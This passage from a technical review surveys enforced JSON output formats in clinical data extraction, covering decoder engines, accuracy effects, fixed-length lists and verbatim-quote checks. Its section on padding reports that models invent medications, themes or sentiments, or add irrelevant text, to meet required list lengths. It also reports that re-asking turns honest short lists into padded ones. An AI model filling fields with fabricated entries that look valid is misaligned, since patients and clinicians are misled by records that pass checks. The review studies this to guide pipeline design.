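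OpenAI's engine rejected most schemas but nearly always produced valid output for those it accepted. Accepting a schema and ignoring part of it is more dangerous than rejecting it, because developers notice a rejection quickly. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 of the 45 feature categories, compared with one for Guidance. XGrammar also reported far fewer errors when it compiled the schemas, so a developer would have had little warning.

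Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts. It often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process features such as `minItems`, `maxItems` and `enum`, and the medication schema uses two of these. With Guidance, by contrast, generation took less than half as long per token as with the model alone on several groups of schemas, because Guidance can insert brackets and key names without running the model when the grammar leaves only one option.

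A grammar built only from a schema can also enforce only what the schema specifies, so it can't enforce rules across fields, such as Murin's rule about the main reason for admission, or check that a quote appears in the note.

Enforcement can also fail when the model reaches its output limit. The mask ensures only that the text so far could still be completed as a valid output, so if the model is cut off halfway through a drug name, the result is a fragment that parsers reject. In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, and truncation is one possible reason the share didn't reach 100%.

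Enforcement sometimes seems not to work as configured. Luo and colleagues used guided decoding in vLLM, a program for running models. On a sample of 21 records, Microsoft's Phi-4 still put code fences around some replies, and BianCang, a model adapted to Chinese medicine, followed the JSON format only 90% of the time. A JSON grammar doesn't allow a reply to start with a backtick, so the mask can't have covered the fenced replies in full. On the full dataset, the three models they tested returned valid JSON for 96.0% to 100% of records. A pipeline therefore needs a validator even when the format is enforced.

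### Seventy admission notes in Taiwan

In a study published in July 2026, Yang and colleagues compared prompt-only and enforced formats at a regional teaching hospital in southern Taiwan. Each model had to improve the wording of an admission note without adding, deleting or changing clinical facts, then return four fields: the revised note and separate lists of changes, missing or unclear information, and safety concerns.

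Nurse practitioners had written the 70 notes in English, half for internal medicine and half for surgery. The researchers ran three open-weight models on a desktop computer: Mistral 7B, a general-purpose version of Llama 3 8B, and Med42, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on medical text. Each model edited every note three times in each format, which gave 1,260 outputs.

| Model | Valid at first attempt, prompt-only (range over three runs) | Valid at first attempt, enforced | Numbers preserved, prompt-only (median) | Numbers preserved, enforced (median) |
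|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medical | 95.7–97.1% | 100% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, general | 97.1–98.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.3–78.6% | 100% | 71.4% | 70.0% |

All 70 outputs in this sample were valid in every run when the format was enforced. With the prompt alone, Mistral still produced 13 to 15 invalid outputs per run after one retry, and ten notes failed in all three runs.

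The prompt-only results would have been worse if the researchers' software had not cut the JSON object out of any surrounding text before parsing it. The general Llama model put introductory text before the object in all 210 of its prompt-only outputs, so a strict parser would have rejected all of them.

The last two columns show the share of numbers in the original note, including laboratory values, doses and dates, that also appeared in the revised note. With the enforced format, the median share was between 33.3% and 70.0%. For the general Llama model, it was significantly lower than with the prompt alone, and the typical revised note also shrank from 100% to 85% of the original's length. The researchers found no significant change for the other two models.

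Enforcement can't be the main cause of the missing numbers, since all three models also dropped many of them in the prompt-only runs. The measure is crude, too, because it ignores numbers attached to letters, so changing "500 mg" to "500mg" counts as a loss. Some of the missing numbers may have been redundant, and no clinician judged whether the revised notes were correct. Still, the prompt forbade deleting clinical facts, and a valid note that has lost two thirds of its numbers needs careful reading before anyone files it.

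#### The layout of the messages

Mistral's poor result may be partly due to the layout of its prompt. Chat models usually receive general instructions in a system message and the specific request in a user message. Mistral's local template didn't support a system message, so the researchers put both in the user message.

To test whether the message layout mattered, they gave the general Llama model both layouts with the same instructions in a prompt-only format, ten times for each note. On the first attempt, 12 of 700 outputs (1.7%) were invalid with separate messages, compared with 55 of 700 (7.9%) with everything in the user message. After one retry, 2 and 35 were still invalid, respectively. Mistral couldn't be tested with separate messages, so it isn't clear how much of its failure rate came from the layout.

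### Whether strict formats reduce accuracy

Researchers have also disagreed about whether a strict format makes a model worse at working out the answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found large drops in scores with JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 76.6% in free text to 29.9% in JSON mode on school maths problems, and from 56.7% to 1.8% on a task that required joining the last letters of several words.

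The order of the fields explains much of the loss on the letter task. All of GPT-3.5's JSON-mode replies gave the answer before the reasoning. A model writes its tokens in order, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. An enforced schema can set the order, and the losses were much smaller when Tam and colleagues tried one with GPT-4o mini. The model scored 91.7% on the maths problems, against 94.6% in free text, and did slightly better than free text on the letter task. Wiest and colleagues used their grammar to make Llama 2 write an excerpt from the history before its true or false answer.

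Given a patient profile and 49 possible diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right diagnosis 84.9% of the time in JSON mode and 41.6% of the time in free text. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the range of possible answers. All these models are now old.

Will Kurt replied in 2024 that the losses came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues followed Kurt's prompts and repeated the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. All four engines they tried matched or beat the model without enforcement. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. Guidance did best overall, but its lead deserves some caution because the researchers publish their benchmark through the Guidance project. The other engines' results still contradict the idea that masking necessarily does harm.

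#### Separating the prompt from the decoder

Lee and colleagues measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately by running the same format prompts with and without the mask. They tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on problems in maths, science and logic. The models answered in free text or in one of four formats.

Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and applying the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask. Accuracy probably fell partly because asking for a format changes how much the model writes. Most formatted answers were shorter than the free-text ones, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most.

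Newer commercial models largely avoided the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing JSON did little or no harm either, but enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." These placeholders satisfy the grammar, so a format check would not catch them.

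In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with eleven open-weight models. When the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, enforcement generally did at least as well as free generation. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from restricting the answer itself. In the letter task, for instance, the schema required exactly four letters because every question had four names. Such a restriction helps only if it fits every case, and a minimum of three drugs doesn't fit a patient who takes two.

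#### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, a pipeline can separate the two. Lee and colleagues had the models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11.

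*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, in which the model reasons freely and the mask applies only to the final answer. The output format was valid every time, and the method added 5 to 20 tokens. When the mask started too early, it cut the reasoning short, and performance fell by more than 30% on maths problems but hardly at all on classification tasks.

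None of these accuracy comparisons used extraction from clinical notes, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to it. Copying a drug name takes little reasoning, and Lee and colleagues expect that simple extraction may lose less accuracy. Deciding from several conflicting entries whether a patient still takes the drug is more like their logic puzzles, so a separate reasoning step is more likely to be worth adding there.

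A second call can also introduce errors. Tam and colleagues found that conversion occasionally changed the result, which slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3 8B. In a medication pipeline, the second call could drop a drug that the first had correctly named. If the shorter list still fits the required format, only someone who compares it with the first reply can see the error.

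## Lists of a fixed length

A fixed number of items means different things in different requests. When a model extracts items from a document, the true number of items, *n*, depends on the document. The invented clinic note names two current drugs, so *n* is 2 even though the prompt specifies three. When a doctor asks for the ten most likely diagnoses, the requested number, *k*, is a convention rather than a fact about the patient, and the doctor expects most of the entries to be wrong.

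### The best possible score

Precision is the share of a list's entries that are true items, and recall is the share of the true items that the list includes. If a list has *k* distinct entries and *t* of them are true, then

precision = *t* / *k* and recall = *t* / *n*.

The list can't contain more true items than the document has, or more than it has places for, so *t* is at most the smaller of *n* and *k*. This sets a limit on one of the two measures whenever *n* and *k* differ:

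- If *n* is below *k*, precision is at most *n*/*k*, though recall can still reach 100%.
- If *n* is above *k*, recall is at most *k*/*n*, though precision can still reach 100%.

For the clinic note, three distinct entries limit precision to 2/3, or 67%. For a patient who takes eight drugs, the same prompt limits recall to 3/8, or 37.5%. These limits apply even to a perfect model, so upgrading the model won't raise them.

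Suppose a model must list exactly three drugs for each patient, and a clinic has four patients who take zero, two, three and eight drugs. The model produces 12 entries, of which at most 0 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 can be correct, and the patients take 13 drugs in all. Precision is therefore at most 67% and recall at most 62%. Only the patient who takes three drugs can get a fully correct list.

The limits work as intended only if no entry repeats another. JSON Schema's `uniqueItems` keyword forbids identical entries, but it compares whole objects, so a list with metformin twice would pass if each entry had a different quote.

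### What models do when the document has too few items

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested this situation on 558 real documents from nine sets. In each set, human annotators had marked one kind of item, such as requests in emails, purchases on receipts or people in Wikipedia sentences. One set is clinical, with 70 passages of three to eight sentences from published case reports, and its items are the patient's medications. Barali and Paudel cleaned the answer lists. To check them, each then counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists, and their counts matched the lists on 35 and 38 documents.

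The experiments used eight open-weight models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters and prompts that requested one, three or five items. A typical prompt contained the instruction "List all the requests.", a JSON schema and the document. The table shows the results for documents with fewer items than the three or five requested. The last column also includes documents with enough items.

| How the request gave the number | Lists longer than the true count | True items left out |
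|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to *k*" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly *k*" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum in the schema, not enforced | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, plus a line saying that fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum in the schema, enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| The same, plus permission to write "N/A" | 51.0% | 13.6% |

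When the request gave no number, the models listed too many items in about a third of cases, which is ordinary extraction error. An unenforced minimum raised that rate by 20.9 percentage points.

To separate the two more clearly, Barali and Paudel looked at documents for which a model had listed the right number of items when no length was specified. An unenforced minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, compared with 5.0% for a maximum. The minimum also didn't lengthen lists when the document already had enough items. The models therefore seem to be adding items to reach the minimum, and merely seeing a number in the schema doesn't have the same effect.

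The 90.1% for an enforced minimum is largely due to the decoder, which blocks the tokens that would end the list early. A model could still fill the remaining places with placeholders or repeats, but it rarely did so when the prompt didn't explicitly invite it.

But enforcement also roughly halved the share of true items left out, since longer lists catch more of them. A team that has a person check every entry might accept that tradeoff. Putting "up to *k*" in the instruction gave the highest F1 score (which combines precision and recall), at 0.60, compared with 0.53 when the instruction gave no number.

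Models that were better at extraction still lengthened their lists. Gemma 4 31B made the fewest overlong lists when the request gave no number (14.4%), but an unenforced minimum raised its rate to 62.5%. Barali and Paudel also ran larger open-weight models on hosted services, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3.2, and all of them lengthened their lists. DeepSeek V3.2 added the most entries, 2.39 on average.

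The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, looks like an exception only because it often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, which the scoring program counted as an empty list. Without that model, the rise is from 35.0% to 59.8%.

The effect was milder in the clinical documents, where an unenforced minimum added 0.28 entries per list, compared with 0.62 across all nine sets, and the share of overlong lists rose by about 15 points. In one case report, the patient had received an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and a β-blocker. Ministral 3 14B, asked for at least five medications, listed all three and then added two entries for drugs the report did not mention: "coronary angiography contrast agent (if applicable)" and sedation during a heart biopsy, also "if applicable".

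#### What fills the empty places

With an unenforced minimum, about a quarter of the extra entries were invented like these, and 62.9% were real text from the document that wasn't the kind of item requested. Most of the rest were true items that the model had split in two. Asked for at least three requests from an email that contained one, Qwen3.5-9B returned that request, the sentence after it, and "Thanks, Alan". From a receipt with one purchase, it returned the purchase, "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL".

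A verbatim check catches almost all invented entries, since only 0.6% of them appeared in the document. But 46.6% of all extra entries passed the check when the minimum length was not enforced, and 65.6% passed when it was. Only 80.6% of the correct entries matched the document exactly, so a pipeline that deletes every entry that fails the check would also lose about a fifth of the correct ones.

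#### A minimum of one

Developers rarely require a list to have at least three items. Barali and Paudel checked the minimum list lengths in the 9,542 real schemas that Geng and colleagues collected. Only 0.3% required two or more entries in a list of strings or objects, while 7.7% required at least one.

Requiring at least one entry guards against empty replies, but it also leads models to list false items when the correct list is empty, as it is for patients who take no medication. On the 105 documents with no true item, the models listed something in 34.9% of cases when the request gave no number, 42.3% when it set a minimum of one without enforcing it, and 82.4% when the minimum was enforced. At that last rate, a medication list would include a drug for most patients who take none.

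#### Attempts at a fix

The simplest fix is to add one sentence to the prompt: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." This brought the share of overlong lists slightly below the share for prompts that gave no number, but it also made the models overcorrect and leave out 24.3% of the true items. Qwen3.5-27B and four of the larger hosted models still wrote longer lists than they did without a number.

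Under an enforced minimum, allowing models to write "N/A" reduced the share of overlong lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used the option. Ministral 3 14B used it too readily. Only 24.3% of its lists were overlong, but it left out 29.4% of the true items, compared with 9.9% without the option.

Setting a maximum list length had little effect on padding but made the models miss more items. When a document had more items than the request allowed, the models tended to drop the later ones. With a maximum in the schema, they omitted the first item in a document 25.9% of the time and the fifth 47.9% of the time. In a long clinic note, they would be most likely to omit the drugs near the end.

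Qwen3.5-9B returned overlong lists more often when it reasoned before answering. With an unenforced minimum, 43–47% of its lists were too long without reasoning and 81–83% with it. In nearly nine out of ten of the padded cases, the reasoning text included a statement that the document had too few items. For Gemma 4 31B, the share rose much less, from 61.8% to 66.1%.

Re-asking did the most damage. Barali and Paudel took each reply that had fallen short of an unenforced minimum and sent it back to the model once with the validation error, as many software libraries do:

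| Model | Overlong lists before the re-ask | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |

Most of the short lists had accurately reflected the document. The error message repeated the minimum, and the models lengthened their lists to meet it. Re-asks can repair a missing bracket or key, but here they turned a visible error into a silent deviation. Nobody has yet tested whether adding "fewer is fine" to the error message would prevent this.

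#### Whether padding is only obedience

If a developer sets `minItems: 3` and the model returns three entries, the output satisfies the schema, so calling it a model failure may seem unfair.

Barali and Paudel accept part of this objection. Their prompts require the model to list all the items and to give at least three, which it can't do truthfully when the document has only one. They decided before the main experiment that the instruction to list all the items should take priority, because it concerns the document at hand, whereas a developer writes a schema once for a whole pipeline. They add that if the minimum took priority, any filler would count as correct, even invented entries. Their main measurement, the change in list length, doesn't depend on this choice.

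The reply is convincing for anyone who uses the data, because a table of medications has to describe the patient, and a row can be false even if the schema required it. It is weaker as a criticism of the models, because the people who wrote the contradictory request share the blame.

When the minimum was not enforced, the models could respond honestly by giving a short list and marking it as short. Gemma 4 31B did so in 18.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Seven of the eight models also shortened their lists when told that fewer items were fine. The safest course is to leave out the minimum wherever the right length depends on the document.

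### Closed models

Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, so the figures above may not apply to the commercial systems that many hospitals buy. The closest evidence is from *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), which tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, on questions with no answer. The inputs included social media posts with thousands of likes but no visible replies, and support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The schema still required a sentiment from a fixed set, a list with a minimum length, and a representative quote.

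GPT-5.5 made something up in 2% of trials when asked about the replies in ordinary prose, and in all 40 trials when it had to fill in the required fields. It never did so when the schema allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in every field.

The results for individual fields are more encouraging about lists. On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in all 20 trials, entries for the minimum-length list in 3, and a quote in none. It could write "no quote available" in a text field, but the sentiment field accepted only the listed values. GPT-5.5 invented list entries much less often than the open-weight models padded theirs, though the sample is small and the result may not carry over. But in the social media test, it listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Models could pad lists even more often when a document contains some true items, because it offers real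 text to copy.

The Claude models broke the format more often. On the social media posts, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in prose in all 40 trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39 of 53, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented an answer in 90%. On the tickets, none of the three invented anything. Opus returned valid JSON in its own structure, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, so the failure would be easy to notice and its cause would be in the output.

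These models were given the format only in the prompt. Usman tried enforcement only on open-weight models, and in 203 trials they never chose the permitted "insufficient evidence" value or null for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. This is worse than Barali and Paudel's result for "N/A". Their instruction told the models when to write "N/A", and most of their documents had at least one true item, so a model could write "N/A" and still give an answer.

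#### A number stated as a fact

Other evidence on closed models comes from proofreading. Dekun Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages by learners of English, each with three to seven errors. The prompt stated an error count that was sometimes two too high or two too low.

When the stated number rose by four, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.28 to 3.74 more errors. The two Gemini models' counts changed by about 0.2 or less, but these models reported too few errors under every prompt, so the small change isn't clear evidence of better judgement.

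In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it repeated that error and added five false ones, including four stray spaces that weren't in the text. A number that is too low can also hide errors. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors when given no number and two when told to expect two.

These prompts stated the number as a fact about the text ("This text has exactly N errors"), which gave a model some reason to treat it as true. A minimum list length in a schema is not a statement about the text. But clinical prompts sometimes do include such facts. Yang points to MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition on finding errors in clinical notes, where each note has one error or none and the organisers included this fact in their own GPT-4 prompt.

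Stating the right number can also make a system look better in testing than it is. In a follow-up with 83 passages, it raised a score based only on the number of errors by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a score for the corrections themselves rose by 0.04. A test that checks whether a medication list has the right length could overstate a system's performance in the same way.

#### Plain miscounting

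Some lists may have the wrong length because the model miscounted. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven older open-weight models how many items were in lists of 3 to 15 words. Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time for lists of ten common words but only 5% of the time for lists of eleven, which it tended to count as twelve. Llama 3.1 70B usually undercounted.

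The models' internal values seemed to contain the right count even when the answer was wrong. A simple statistical readout recovered it in 85–96% of those cases. Making three of the models write out the items before counting them removed nearly all the errors.

Miscounting probably doesn't explain the padding above, because the lists were short and the models' reasoning often mentioned the shortfall. Miscounting matters more when a schema has a field such as `number_of_medications`. That field should come after the list, though it is better to count the entries with ordinary code.

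### Lists of possible diagnoses

A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. Researchers mostly score such lists by top-*k* accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* entries. If each case has one correct diagnosis, a list of ten that includes it still has nine wrong entries. Those nine belong in the list because the request was for possibilities, but they would be errors if a pipeline stored all ten in a table of the patient's conditions.

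Early studies often didn't specify how many diagnoses the model should list. Tenner, Cottone and Chavez (2024), in *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 forty difficult published cases and asked only for a differential diagnosis. The lists had between 3 and 12 entries, seven on average, and their length appeared random. The correct diagnosis was on 42.5% of them. When the researchers asked the model to narrow each list to one diagnosis, it was right in 27.5% of cases and had dropped the correct diagnosis in six of the forty.

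A model that lists more diagnoses than another doesn't necessarily include the correct one more often. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, DeepSeek-R1 listed 11.9 diagnoses on average and included the correct one in 48% of 100 cases. In an earlier study of 70 cases, GPT-4 listed 9.0 on average and included the correct one in 64%.

#### Three, five or ten

Recent studies usually fix the number of items in a list, but the number varies. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, asked four models for three diagnoses. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used lists of five from GPT-4. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked seven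 models for ten. The prompt in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) also fixes the length through its layout, which has ten numbered lines for the model to fill in.

Other prompts set only a minimum or a maximum. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* describes a prompt that asks for at least ten diagnoses, and *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) describes one that asks for at most seven. In the second paper, the correct answer is a list of several diagnoses that experts considered reasonable, so the limits on precision and recall apply again. If the experts named three, a model that names seven distinct diagnoses can't have a precision above 3/7, or about 43%.

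Researchers rarely explain how they chose the length of the list. *MedClarify* (2026) gives three reasons for using five diagnoses: the number suits clinical practice, earlier work had found little gain from longer lists, and each extra diagnosis would require two more prompts in a later step.

There is also little information on whether the models kept to the requested number. Wang and colleagues report that they could score every response, but that doesn't mean every list had three entries. Neither they nor Yu and colleagues include list length among their outcome measures. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to merge identical or similar diagnoses before scoring, so a list with ten lines could have had fewer than ten different diagnoses.

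The total number of items in a study sometimes indicates how closely models kept to the requested list length. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* covers 392 cases and three old models, LLaMA2, Bard and GPT-4. Full lists of ten would have produced 11,760 diagnoses, and the analysis includes 11,698. If nothing else removed entries, the models came within about 0.5% of the requested total. Listing ten plausible diseases is easier than finding three drugs in a note that names two, because a model can nearly always produce another disease.

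Training can also set the length. The models in *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) listed between 3.5 and 7.4 diagnoses on average before further training on diagnostic reasoning, and about ten afterwards.

#### How the length changes the score

Counting more entries from the same list can never lower top-*k* accuracy, because each extra entry is another chance to include the correct diagnosis. How much accuracy rises depends on the model and the cases. In the study of 392 cases, GPT-4's accuracy was 54.6% for the first diagnosis and 86.7% for the first ten.

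The cut-off can also change how a model compares with a doctor. *ChatGPT-5 vs oral medicine experts for rank-based differential diagnosis of oral lesions* reports results at three levels of difficulty, which add up to 100 lesions:

| | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis in the first three |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 52% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 77% |
| Human expert | 79% | 88% |

The expert leads ChatGPT-5 by 27 points on the first diagnosis and by 16 points on the first three. A study that reported only the score for the first three would make the model look closer to the expert.

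Asking a model for a longer list can change its first answer, so shortening a long list afterwards may not give the same result as requesting a short one. When Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a single diagnosis in each of 20 radiology cases, it was right in 75% of them. When they asked for five, the first was right in 65% of cases and one of the five was right in 80%. The drop from 75% to 65% is a difference of only two cases.

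The scoring rule can exaggerate the gain from a longer list. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* compares a prompt for one diagnosis with a prompt for three, and accuracy rises from 87.1% to 97.6%. Some patients had more than one correct diagnosis, and the researchers counted an answer as right only if it included all of them. A single diagnosis is always marked wrong for a patient with two, so part of the increase comes from the *k*/*n* limit on recall.

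Whether a shorter or longer list scores better depends on the measure. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnoses made early in an emergency visit, includes a specially trained model that gave only 1.2 diagnoses on average. Its recall rose from 0.51 for the first entry to 0.54 for the first five, while the recall of leading general models rose by 0.16 to 0.20. The short lists scored better on measures that penalise wrong entries. A screen that shows one working diagnosis needs a good first entry, while a doctor who wants to avoid overlooking anything needs a broad list.

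In *GuideSkill* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick a final diagnosis from a set of candidates. Larger sets contained the correct diagnosis more often, but the accuracy of the final choice didn't always improve accordingly.

Doctors also have difficulty using lists of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw five ranked diagnoses did about as well as those who worked alone. When the top diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists who saw the list followed it in 63–80% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was also wrong. Those who saw a single diagnosis followed it in 25–31% of cases when it was wrong.

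## Quotation marks and word-for-word evidence

Besides fixing the length of the list, the medication prompt requires a sentence for each drug, copied from the note in double quotes. This requirement combines two rules. The quotation marks must show where the text starts and stops, and the text between them must occur in the note. People call both rules "quoting", but a model can follow either one and break the other, and a parser can detect only punctuation errors.

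### Quotation marks as punctuation

JSON opens and closes every string with a double quotation mark, so a string that contains one needs care. American notes often record height in feet and inches, with a double mark for the inches:

```text
{"height": "5'11""}
```

The parser takes the mark after 11 as the end of the string. It then expects a comma or a closing bracket, finds another quotation mark, and stops with an error. The solution is to put a backslash before the inner mark, which programmers call escaping it:

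```json
{"height": "5'11\""}
```

The parser now treats the inner mark as text and removes the backslash, so the program receives 5'11". The JSON standard, as reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2023), requires quotation marks, backslashes and control characters to be escaped. Line breaks are control characters, so a model that copies a passage spanning two lines of a note has to write `\n` where the first line ends.

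Models sometimes write JSON with the syntax of another language. In the hospital notes that Neveditsin and colleagues used, one breathing rate came out as `"10 - 20" + " insp/min"`. Many programming languages use a plus sign to join two strings, but JSON doesn't allow it.

Quotation marks may be harder for models than brackets because the opening and closing marks look the same. In one test in *LatentMD* (2026), models wrote Python code containing triple-quoted text that itself included triple quotation marks. The large and commercial models did worst. Depending on the version of the test, a parser could read only 32–68% of their outputs, compared with 91–98% for the small models. JSON with deeply nested brackets parsed every time, but that part of the test varied only the brackets, so it didn't measure how well models escape quotation marks inside JSON strings.

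An enforced format can turn this parsing failure into a silent deviation. Suppose a note reads: Reports "crushing" chest pain since Monday. The model starts to copy the sentence but omits the backslash before "crushing". The parser would fail if the format were set only in the prompt, but an enforcement engine accepts the mark as the end of the string and then allows only a comma or a closing bracket. The output is valid, but the quote field contains only the word "Reports". A verbatim check would pass it too, since that word occurs in the note.

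#### Curly and doubled marks

Word processors often replace straight quotation marks with curly ones. Ecma International's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* allows only the straight mark around a string, so a parser rejects `{“height”: “180 cm”}`. Inside a string, a curly mark needs no escaping. Converting every curly mark to a straight one before parsing can break a correct reply, because curly marks inside a string become unescaped straight ones. Converting them after parsing is safer.

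The medication prompt also invites doubled marks. It asks for a sentence "in double quotes", but JSON already puts marks around every string, so a model may add a second pair:

```text
{"quote": ""Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily.""}
```

If the prompt asks for a quote "in double quotes" and the model adds a second pair of marks inside the JSON string's own, the parser reads the first two marks as an empty string and fails at the next character. If the model escapes the extra pair, the JSON is valid, but the value includes quotation marks that aren't in the note, so a simple search for it will fail. Leaving the words "in double quotes" out of the prompt avoids both problems.

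Software can repair some of these faults. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent, a program in which a model issues commands to a computer, that failed when the model put C code with unescaped quotation marks into a JSON field. The repair step finds the mark followed by the next expected key, treats it as the end of the string, and escapes every earlier mark within the string. Better prompts can also help. In *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), which isn't clinical, Llama 3 sometimes added extra quotation marks or left out commas. Clearer instructions and consistently formatted examples reduced the share of unreadable outputs from 16% to 2%.

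### Checking that the words are in the source

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) makes a typical request for word-for-word evidence when its prompt asks for the "shortest exact substring" of a note that documents a given fact. A substring is an unbroken run of characters within a longer text. Developers like this rule because software needs no medical knowledge to search for a substring.

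Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, used a strict form of the verbatim check:

1. If the quote begins or ends with quotation marks, remove them.
2. In both the quote and the source, replace every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with a single space, and trim the ends.
3. Search the source for the quote as one unbroken substring. The quote passes if the search finds it.

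They also rejected empty quotes. Most programming languages count the empty string as a substring of every text, so a blank quote would otherwise always pass.

Even this strict check accepts some misleading quotes. If the note reads "No evidence of pneumonia", the quote "evidence of pneumonia" passes. If the dose is 15 mg, the quote "5 mg" passes, because a match can start in the middle of a word or number.

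The check also rejects harmless differences, such as a hyphen in place of a dash, or a capital letter where the model began copying in the middle of a sentence. Many developers therefore loosen it. Each way of doing so also lets some errors through, as these invented examples show:

| What the check tolerates | Harmless difference | Harmful difference |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of case | "takes metformin" for "Takes metformin" | "mg" (milligrams) for "Mg" (magnesium) |
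| Changes of punctuation and spacing | "twice-daily" for "twice daily" | "15 mg" for "1.5 mg" |
| An ellipsis in place of omitted words | "Takes metformin … twice daily" | "Takes lisinopril … because of muscle pain" |
| A few different characters | "metfornin" for "metformin" | "800 mg" for "500 mg" |

The ellipsis in the third row joins the start of one sentence in the clinic note to the end of the next, which makes lisinopril look like a treatment for muscle pain. The last row describes fuzzy matching, which scores how similar the quote is to the closest passage in the source. *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) uses it on patient records and flags quotes that don't match. Fuzzy matching works well on untidy notes, but "Takes metformin 800 mg twice daily." differs from the true sentence in only one of 35 characters, so any threshold loose enough to allow a typing error would also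 accept the wrong dose.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, chose a middle course. Their check ignores case and the differences between curly and straight quotation marks and between types of dash. It also removes list bullets and reference markers, but it keeps decimal points, so 15 can't match 1.5. It permits ellipses if the fragments occur in the source in the same order, but disregards fragments shorter than ten characters if at least two longer ones remain. "Takes metformin … 850 mg … twice daily" would therefore pass as a quote from the clinic note, even though the note gives the dose as 500 mg. Few quotes in their study relied on an ellipsis, so this gap can't have affected the results much.

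The effect of ignoring differences in case and formatting depends on the model. Claude Opus 5 matched the source character for character in 99.5% of its quotes. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 44.8%, which rose to 68.7% when those differences were ignored.

#### Strict and normalised rates compared

In *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026) more directly measured the effect of loosening the check. Their models read public records of genetics experiments and parts of the published papers, then identified the mouse strains or cell lines used. Each answer needed supporting quotes.

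Two checks tested the quotes from four models on a sample of 500 experiments. The strict check already ignored case and extra spaces, while the normalised check removed everything except letters and digits. All four models scored above 98% on the normalised check, but GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 were "notably worse" at word-for-word copying.

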